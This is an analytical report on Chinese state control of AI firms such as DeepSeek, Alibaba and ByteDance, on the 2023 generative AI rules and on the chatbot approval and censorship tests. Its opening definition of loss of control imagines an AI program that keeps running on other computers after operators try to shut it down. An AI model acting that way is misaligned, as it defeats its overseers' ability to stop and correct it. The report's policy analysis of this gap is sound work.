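# How the Chinese State Controls AI Companies, and What It Says and Does About Losing Control of AI

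## The Party, the regulators and the AI companies

Commercial companies build China's most advanced AI, and the Chinese government influences much of what they do. Regulators approve chatbots before the public can use them. Officials reportedly make some leading AI researchers ask permission to travel abroad. The government also screens foreign takeovers, and in the summer of 2026 it discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) directs the state and its regulators.

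This report uses the word "control" in two senses. State control is the government's power over AI companies, their staff, their money and their models' output. A regulator exercises it, for example, by refusing to let a chatbot launch. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as when a program keeps running on other computers after its operators have tried to shut it down.

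The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, deals with both, which makes them easy to confuse. It wrote its early AI rules mainly to protect the state's existing control over online content, a goal officials call "content security". Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes how the agency has widened its work over about two years to cover other risks, including psychological harm and AI-enabled cyberattacks. In 2025 two bodies under the CAC published a catalogue of AI risks that discusses loss of human control at length.

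### The companies

DeepSeek, based in the eastern city of Hangzhou, is probably the Chinese AI developer best known abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded and runs it, and its parent company is High-Flyer, a quantitative investment firm. Its far larger competitors include Alibaba, the e-commerce company, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, which runs Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. Younger companies that specialize in AI include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax. Baidu and Tencent also build models.

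These are companies, not state laboratories. Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly traded, while ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek have raised their money privately. Z.ai's market value was $95 billion and MiniMax's was $17.7 billion in June 2026, and Moonshot was valued at $30 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time that month, in a round of about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Jiang's sources said Liang was the largest backer, putting in around 20 billion yuan of his own money. There had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round.

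The state's share grew in the second round, in October, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* first reported the details. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. Company registration records, which are better evidence than a leak, confirm some of the investors' names. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the records list the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

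These investors got little formal say in the company. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explains that the second-round money went into a partnership that owns about 17.3% of DeepSeek, and that the investors have no votes. Most first-round investors accepted similar terms, but the national AI fund did not. If each investor's stake is proportional to what it paid, state investors own roughly 5% of the company.

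DeepSeek is an extreme case of a common arrangement. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents for firms including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Cheng and Lim found that the state typically holds a minority stake and exerts influence through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business from day to day. They acknowledge that public records do not capture every channel of influence. Ownership is also a poor guide to what a regulator can demand, since the CAC can keep a company's chatbot off the market without owning any shares in the company.

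### The agencies and the Party above them

No single ministry runs AI policy. The account below of who does what follows Sheehan and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned US–China dialogue about AI safety. The material on local governments follows Cheng and Lim.

| Body | What it does in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers and tests models before launch |
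| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner | Plans investment and computing infrastructure; coordinates AI policy between ministries |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Runs export controls and other trade tools |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses; sets technical standards; co-signs the CAC's rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research; advises the leadership on where the science is heading |
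| Ministry of Public Security, the police | Enforces network security and investigates cybercrime |
| Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Provincial and city governments | Offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants; set up innovation zones |

The CAC is the most important regulator for a company launching a product, but it usually issues rules jointly with other bodies. It and six others issued the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for generative AI services. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry jointly published opinions on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

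The NDRC's role is newer and less visible. Its main job is economic planning, and before 2023 its interest in AI was largely in data centres. According to Sheehan, ChatGPT alarmed the leadership, which had spent 2020 to 2022 cracking down on technology companies, and the leadership then asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Nobody announced this, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second in the list of signatories on key regulations. It also has influence in disputes about money and technology leaving the country. MOFCOM may open such a case or manage parts of it, but the Asia Society's analysts note that the NDRC can step in when the technology or the capital is sensitive enough.

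The state and the Party have parallel hierarchies. State ministries answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, while Party commissions led by members of the top leadership set the political direction. According to Sheehan, the Party holds the real power and exercises it through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. The commissions guide and approve the detailed requirements but do not usually draft them.

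The two hierarchies merge at the CAC, which is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Party leader Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed the CAC since 2018, also directs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. A company that files its chatbot with the CAC is therefore dealing with a technical regulator run by a senior propaganda official. In 2023 the science ministry likewise became the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology.

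Cheng and Lim find that local governments rely far more on financial support than on penalties to bring AI firms into line with national goals. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* credits decades of support from provincial, city and district governments for the success of DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou technology firms. It also describes a "chain leader system" that Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, introduced in 2019. Under this system, senior local officials work closely with the heads of industry associations to manage supply chains. The foundation treats the system as both a form of support and an extension of Party control, which is probably right.

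### Formal and informal tools

China has no single AI law. Scholars have drafted comprehensive ones, but the drafts have no legal effect. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a series of measures from the CAC and other bodies, each aimed at a particular technology or use. Other formal tools include general laws, licences for controlled exports, and filings, in which a company registers an algorithm or model with the regulator. According to the Asia Society, generative AI services get clearance mainly through the CAC's filing system.

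When the state uses a formal tool, outsiders can see the requirement, the deadline and the companies' response. In April 2026 the CAC and other authorities announced rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, to take effect in mid-July. They were worried about emotional dependence, particularly among minors. ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao told its users it would close its feature for building custom AI personas on 15 July and pointed them to a separate companion app. Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao issued similar notices.

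The informal tools include summonses to meetings, verbal guidance and approval for individual trips, and usually leave no public text. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to the story, as carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The information that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended came from three unnamed people who were not authorised to speak to the media, as China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) notes. Many outlets repeated the report without adding new sources.

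Knowledge of these tools comes in this form for several reasons. Officials publish nothing that a journalist could quote. The people involved need permission to talk, and their employers depend on the same officials for clearance to launch products. Foreigners have trouble even getting a meeting. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) describes a fact-finding trip on which Chinese technology firms declined to see a delegation of advisers to the US Congress. The government's own workings are also hard to establish. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group on AI but cannot confirm it, and he describes parts of his map as informed speculation.

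An anonymous report can be good evidence that something happened but weak evidence of how widely it applies or what happens to someone who refuses. Rules published later sometimes supply part of the missing detail. Bloomberg's unnamed sources had been describing travel approval for AI staff since May 2026, and new State Council rules took effect on 15 September. According to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, the rules expressly let authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The practice now has a legal basis, although the names on the list remain secret.

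### How unified is the system?

Western analysts disagree about whether the Party, the regulators and the AI companies amount to a single actor. *Red Lines*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, holds that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". On this view, the Party can use a Chinese AI company whenever it likes, because it tolerates no independent centres of power. The evidence cited is mainly CNAS's own work from 2019 and 2021 on Chinese AI strategy and the fusion of military and civilian industry. *Red Lines* also argues that foreign dependence on cheap Chinese models would give Beijing leverage even if no official gave an order, an argument that does not depend on the state being unified.

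The Asia Society's analysts describe China's system as "fragmented by design". Agencies push overlapping agendas and check one another, and Xi has divided the AI portfolio among senior leaders so that no single chain of command controls all of it. Cai Qi oversees the internet regulator, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning. A second vice premier, He Lifeng, has a network of allies inside the NDRC, and a third, Zhang Guoqing, supervises industry. The analysts' main criticism is that the institutes that can test advanced models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lack the authority to act on what they find, while the bodies with authority were not built to evaluate frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. They find a similar gap in Washington.

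Sheehan describes one example of this rivalry, the creation of the National Data Administration. The government set it up under the NDRC in 2023 to put data to economic use, which took some power over data away from the CAC. Its first director came from the CAC. Sheehan reads this as a possible political compromise, which agencies would need less if they all simply followed the same orders.

Much of the disagreement arises because CNAS asks whether a company could refuse the Party, while the Asia Society asks whether the state can settle on a policy for frontier AI and has anyone able to judge the models. There is less public evidence on whether companies could refuse than CNAS's language suggests. Three rivals withdrew their companion features before a deadline, but companies in many countries do that when a law changes. The closed meetings about overseas access come closer to showing the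 state using its powers over companies, but they can also be read as consultation, and Cheng and Lim argue that Chinese AI firms help shape the rules that bind them. DeepSeek's founder has taken billions of yuan from state investors and kept voting control.

Still, no company in these accounts openly defies an order. That seems the safer part of the CNAS view, and it is consistent with what the Asia Society reports about divided agencies. The CAC can keep a chatbot from the public, but according to the Asia Society's analysts, no Chinese body yet has both the expertise and the authority to decide whether the underlying model is dangerous.

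## The 2023 generative AI rules and their stated aims

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) draws its authority over chatbots mainly from its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a regulation of 24 short articles. It covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video and similar content. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, call it the world's first legally binding instrument aimed specifically at this technology. Although "interim" implies that more permanent rules will follow, the law firm DLA Piper's guide *AI Laws of the World* (2026) still listed the Interim Measures among China's AI rules in January 2026.

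The CAC released a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and took public comments until 10 May. A CAC office meeting approved a revised text on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed and a week before Elon Musk arrived in China for talks in which he says he warned officials about superintelligence. The heads of seven agencies issued the rules on 10 July, the CAC published them on its website on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The dates do not show which revisions the CAC had made by 23 May and which it made later to satisfy the other six agencies.

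### Two earlier rules

China already had two regulations on particular kinds of algorithm. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) followed their vocabulary back through state media and found that both grew out of the Party's worries about online content.

One earlier set of rules began with concerns about Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. Its algorithms picked stories for each reader, which weakened the Party's ability to choose what everyone saw, and a backlash against such apps started in 2017. The CAC and three other agencies signed rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy" and manually adjust their lists of trending topics to suit "mainstream value orientations". The final rules also protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, following a public outcry over a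 magazine article about delivery workers whose apps set dangerously short delivery times. Users also gained the right to switch recommendations off.

These rules created the algorithm registry, which later regulations reuse. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, require a provider to file within 10 working days of starting a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider reports the type of algorithm, where it is used and the results of a self-assessment. The regulator then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing. When officials first met companies to discuss filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors.

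The other regulation, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), covers synthetic media. Technology companies promoted the term "deep synthesis" because it sounded less alarming than "deepfakes". Three agencies signed the regulation on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. It requires providers to verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the results, label material that could mislead the public, and counter rumours.

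OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing. The synthetic media rules formally covered chatbots, since their definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, but Sheehan (2023) reports in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that CAC officials judged them insufficient. A label helps people recognise a fake video but does little about a model that can write on almost any subject. The rules also applied only to services delivered over the internet. Some Chinese scholars thought the existing rules were enough, but Zou and Zhang argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had made the content risks much greater than the synthetic media rules were designed to handle.

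### The aims in Article 1

Under Article 1, the stated purposes of the Interim Measures are to promote the "healthy development and standardized application" of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the legal rights of citizens and organisations.

The Interim Measures list development first among their aims, which neither earlier regulation did. The recommendation rules mention it last, after core socialist values, national security and legal rights, and the synthetic media rules leave it out of their aims. In the Interim Measures, socialist values move down to Article 4. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal importance, with supervision that is "inclusive" and "prudent". The Measures also cite a law on promoting science and technology as part of their legal basis, which neither earlier regulation does. Zou and Zhang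 connect this to Beijing's wider effort to lead in AI and rely less on foreign technology.

But the order of a list is weak evidence of priorities. Sheehan, writing just before the final text appeared, concluded that the overriding goal of China's AI regulations was to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially its control of information. He ranked the social and economic effects of AI second and industrial leadership third, and considered becoming a global model for regulation only a "nice-to-have".

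In an official question-and-answer document on the Measures, the government lists more specific problems: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. In the same answer, it quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, to value the development of 通用人工智能 and guard against risks. The term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", but the risks the government goes on to describe are those of existing chatbots.

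### What a provider must do

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve ideals, including prosperity, harmony, the rule of law and patriotism. It then lists what they must not generate, starting with political content: incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, threats to national security and interests, damage to the national image, separatism, and harm to national unity or social stability. The list also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and "false and harmful information". The article describes all of this as content that laws and regulations already prohibit, so it largely extends existing censorship to a new technology.

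The rest of Article 4 would be less surprising in a European law. Providers must take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, avoid monopolistic practices, and not endanger people's physical or mental health, privacy or reputation.

Under Article 9, a provider has the responsibilities of a content producer. Companies that offer a model only through an API also count as providers. Chinese law had generally separated the people who make content from the services that carry it, and a service was liable only if it knew, or should have known, about a violation. A chatbot company now has both sets of duties, which Zou and Zhang say is a first in Chinese regulation. Some Chinese commentators consider this too heavy a burden. Zou and Zhang defend it, arguing that a provider's training decisions help determine the output, even though users write the prompts.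 A company with this much responsibility for its model's answers has good reason to make the model refuse too often rather than too seldom.

Articles 7 and 8 require providers to train their models on data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Companies often pay people to annotate training data, for example by marking which of two answers is better. Under the Measures, providers must give these workers clear rules and training, and spot-check their work. Article 12 applies the synthetic media rules to the visible labels that mark images and videos as machine-made.

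Providers also owe duties to their users. They must take measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on or addicted to the service. They may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep records that identify a user, and they must answer requests to see, correct or delete personal data. They must give users a convenient way to file complaints and publish a deadline for responding. Users can also complain directly to the authorities.

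A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by methods such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Providers must also enforce the rules on their users. If someone uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter.

### Assessments, inspections and penalties

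Article 17 is the most important provision for a company with a new chatbot. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase from older internet rules for services that could sway opinion or help people organise. Providers of these services must conduct a security assessment and file their algorithms in the registry. Whether Article 17 applies depends on a service's possible influence on the public, regardless of how capable the model is or what it could do with access to other computers.

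Article 17 does not expressly require the assessment to take place before launch. Conventus Law (2023) interprets it as requiring this, and the CAC has applied it that way. But Article 23 requires a licence only where another law requires one, and Conventus Law found no licence specifically for generative AI. The present approval system therefore depends heavily on the CAC applying Article 17 beyond what its text provides.

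Article 19 gives regulators the power to inspect providers. A provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for annotating that data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, interpret this as requiring providers to hand over the actual training data and algorithms. The wording is less definite. It requires providers to explain the data but doesn't specify how much support is necessary. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

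Under Article 20, if a foreign service reaches people in mainland China without complying with Chinese law, the CAC notifies the relevant institutions to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but Sun and Zeng note that sellers on the Taobao shopping site offered ChatGPT logins soon after its release.

Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism and order corrections. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

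### From the April draft to the July text

The draft was much stricter than the final version. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the draft in Chinese and English, and Cai Peng of the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun compared the two versions clause by clause.

| Subject | Draft of 11 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Healthy development and standardised application | Adds national security, the public interest and legal rights |
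| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if there is no service to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before serving the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
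| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report it; no three-month deadline |
| Users' real names | Required | No explicit requirement |
| Dependence and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
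| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Foreign services | No separate article | The CAC can have them blocked |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None beyond those in other laws |

The new limit on security assessments follows a proposal from seven Chinese scholars. The draft rules treated every public generative AI service as capable of influencing opinion. The scholars wanted assessments only for services that actually had that capability, according to *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). The agencies adopted the idea but did not specify which services qualify, so the CAC still had wide discretion. They also replaced the draft's instruction to submit the assessment to the CAC before launch with a reference to "relevant national regulations".

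The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. None could do so, because large language models learn from enormous quantities of internet text, much of it wrong, biased or contradictory, and nobody can check it all. The final text instead requires developers to work on improving the data. A regulator can ask what a company did, but one false statement in the training set is no longer a violation. The agencies made the same change for the model's answers, which was sensible because language models sometimes produce false statements. The Library of Congress' *China*, a legal summary from July 2023, reports that the agencies also removed the provider's responsibility for the legitimacy of its data sources. That overstates the change, because Article 7 still requires lawful sources.

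The exemption for research is harder to assess because translators disagree about the draft. In DigiChina's English version, the draft applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products as well as to public services, so it would have covered a university experiment. Sun and Zeng call this translation misleading and read the original as covering development and use only for services offered to the public. The Chinese wording seems to support their reading. If so, the final text mostly made an existing limit explicit.

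Duan Zhichao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun judged that the exemption still greatly reduced the compliance burden while a model was in development. They also expected it to reassure companies that wanted to use AI internally to improve efficiency. The two earlier regulations are not limited to services for the public in this way.

Some other concessions were smaller than they appear. The final text omits the real-name requirement, but the draft had attributed it to the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, and the synthetic media rules also contain one. The fine dropped from the draft would have been at most about $13,920 by the Library of Congress's conversion. By comparison, regulators had fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices during the earlier crackdown on technology companies. A large company would probably fear a suspension far more than the draft's fine,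 and the agencies kept their power to order suspensions.

### Growth and control

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, attributes the softening to the government's loss of confidence. ChatGPT had caused alarm, and American export controls from October 2022 threatened Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, the month before the final text appeared. Carnegie sees a recurring pattern in which the leadership promotes growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong.

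Chinese legal scholars made arguments that allowed lighter regulation to be defended as a security policy. Zhang Linghan, a prominent AI law scholar, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and Wang Liming argued that falling behind technologically was a greater danger to China than the other risks. Companies also pressed for changes. Carnegie says Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot chatbot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. Sun and Zeng name SenseTime and Xiaomi among the other companies whose comments appear to have influenced the text, though they infer this from the companies' public statements and the revisions that followed.

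Any competent regulator would probably have revised the requirement for perfectly accurate training data, whatever the state of the economy, because such a rule either stops the industry or goes unenforced. The dropped profiling ban and the narrower protection against addiction are better evidence for Carnegie's account, because companies could have complied with the original versions of both, and the changes left users with less protection.

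The state gave up requirements that would have slowed Chinese developers but kept or extended those that protect the Party's rule. The agencies deleted a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order, but in the same article they banned content that threatens national security and interests, damages the national image or harms social stability. They also added a duty to report illegal content and the power to block foreign services. The state seems to have regarded growth and control of information as compatible, as long as companies did the filtering.

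### What the text leaves out

None of the 24 articles in the Measures mentions AGI, autonomous AI or loss of control. The Measures do not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking or self-copying, or to be able to shut a model down. They also set no threshold of computing power or capability above which stricter rules apply.

A few provisions are related to loss of control, but none addresses it. Article 13 requires a "safe, stable and continuous" service, but its purpose is to keep the service available to users. Article 14 obliges a provider to stop generation when it finds illegal content. An order under Article 21 to suspend a service would stop public access to a chatbot, but the company could still run the model on its own computers. The draft came slightly closer by requiring providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software, which the final text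 replaced with a general reference to illegal activities. Both versions concern misuse by a person and do not cover a model that acts against its operators' wishes.

The stated aims mostly concern what models generate, along with how companies treat data, competitors and users. "National security" in Article 1 is broad enough to include a system that escapes human control, but no later article applies it that way. Article 4 addresses national security by listing content that a model must not generate.

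The omission is partly due to timing, since chatbots in 2023 mainly answered questions and the agencies were responding to them quickly. But in September 2021 an expert committee connected to the science ministry had already issued ethical norms, included in Sheehan's list of governance documents, that called for humans to maintain control over AI. Those norms were general guidance, and the agencies that wrote binding rules two years later did not turn the principle into a duty for developers.

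The exemption in Article 2 also limits what the Measures could do about such a danger. A model might first escape its developers' control during training or internal use, before anyone outside the company can use it. Duan and colleagues read Article 2 as excluding the development and use of any generative AI technology that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. On that reading, the Interim Measures would not apply to a company that trained a far more capable model and used it only in its own laboratory.

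## How a chatbot is approved and what it must refuse

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the provider of an influential chatbot to conduct a security assessment, but it doesn't set the criteria for passing. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published the details in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China later issued a fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents use the word 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", and deal mainly with the content a model learns from and produces.

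### From application to launch

If a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public, it must file its algorithms with the central CAC and separately file the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. When people talk about the approval of a Chinese chatbot, they usually mean the service filing.

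The company tests the model itself or pays an outside firm to do it. Under the 2024 document, the assessment report must mark each requirement as conforming, not conforming or not applicable, with evidence attached. Failing a requirement doesn't automatically end the application. The company can show that another measure has the same effect, or explain what it has done so far and how it plans to comply. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part.

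Regulators then review the report. They may comment or ask for changes, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on an October 2023 draft of the 2024 document. The firm advises companies to talk to the authorities before testing. The CAC also tests models before launch. Its public notices describe services as completing their filing with the national office, so the provincial office probably takes the application and the national office gives final clearance. It is less clear which office runs which tests.

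Filing takes two months on average in Beijing, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a summary of a city government press conference. Officials credited one-on-one guidance for companies and said that 216 large models had completed filing in the city, more than anywhere else in China. They were promoting their own service, and the average probably excludes the time companies spend preparing their applications.

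If a company builds an app on someone else's model and that model has already completed filing, the local CAC office only has to register the app. The 2024 document tells providers that use another company's model to choose one that has completed filing, which keeps unfiled foreign models out of Chinese public services. Foreign companies can file too. A November headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple had completed filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops.

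### How many services have approval

The first 11 providers won approval on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 apps or features registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

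| Date | Services filed | Apps and features registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count services, and one company can file several. Many are narrow business tools, so not all of the 1,245 services compete with DeepSeek. The growth shows that the process isn't a bottleneck for the industry as a whole. In September and October 2026 alone, 133 services completed filing, including three that run on phones. The CAC's notice omits the number of applications that failed or that companies withdrew, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from it.

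### After launch

Once a chatbot is open to the public, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. Under the 2025 standard, the provider must screen what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and suspend people who keep entering banned material. The 2024 document set the limit at three banned entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number and announce it. An important update to the model requires a new in-house assessment.

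TC260 issued guidelines for responding to incidents in September 2025. They sort incidents into four levels of severity and require companies to report significant ones to regulators. *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most severe level. Concordia found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines.

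The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products is more than six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. Some of the products may have had approval and broken other rules, but the size of the gap suggests that many AI products reach users without approval.

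### The 31 risks

Both versions of the requirements use the same list of 31 risks. The first group of risks repeats the political and moral prohibitions in Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost word for word. A company must build a list of banned keywords and a bank of test questions, with minimum numbers for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
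|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
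| Answers unfit for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and the question bank at least 2,000. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the rest. It should update the questions at least once a month and the keywords at least once a week, so it can add keywords for a new scandal or slogan within days.

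Many of these risks would appear on a list of AI harms in any country. The political ones are much vaguer, and a company has to guess how officials will interpret "harming the national image". One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions that offers some guidance. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, examined the questions in 2025 and found that they treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Academic research and public art can count as extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China can count as a national security risk.

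### Limits on training data

The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and must discard the source if the share is over 5%.

Suppose a company samples 1,000 articles from a foreign news site and finds that 60 of them criticise the Party in ways the rules prohibit. At 6%, the company can't train on any of the site, including the 940 articles about football, business and the weather. The rule most affects sources that cover Chinese politics freely. The 2024 document also bars companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard omits that clause but still requires a "reasonable" mix of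 foreign and domestic data.

Companies must then filter the data they keep. In the final check, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of banned material. Software also checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

A companion standard covers training data in more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. It notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering accounts of China.

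### How many answers may fail

The model itself goes through three main tests. The first covers all 31 risks, and the other two check that it refuses the questions it should and answers the rest.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result | Errors allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 15 |
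| Answers questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

A model passes the first test if it produces banned content in response to at most 100 of the 1,000 questions. The company runs this test twice, once with human reviewers and once with software. A 10 per cent margin is generous for a censorship system, but the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a model that fails one in ten of them would probably fail far less often in ordinary use.

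The 90% rule alone does not ensure that a model handles political questions correctly. If a company writes only the minimum 50 questions each on subversion, national security and separatism, those 150 questions make up 7.5% of a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 will then contain about 75 of them. A model could get all 75 wrong and still pass with 92.5% if it handled everything else correctly.

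The refusal test closes most of this gap. The company must write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. In a set of 500, at least 60 questions therefore cover the same three political risks, and a sample of 300 would include about 36 of them. A model that answered all 36 would make more than twice the 15 errors allowed.

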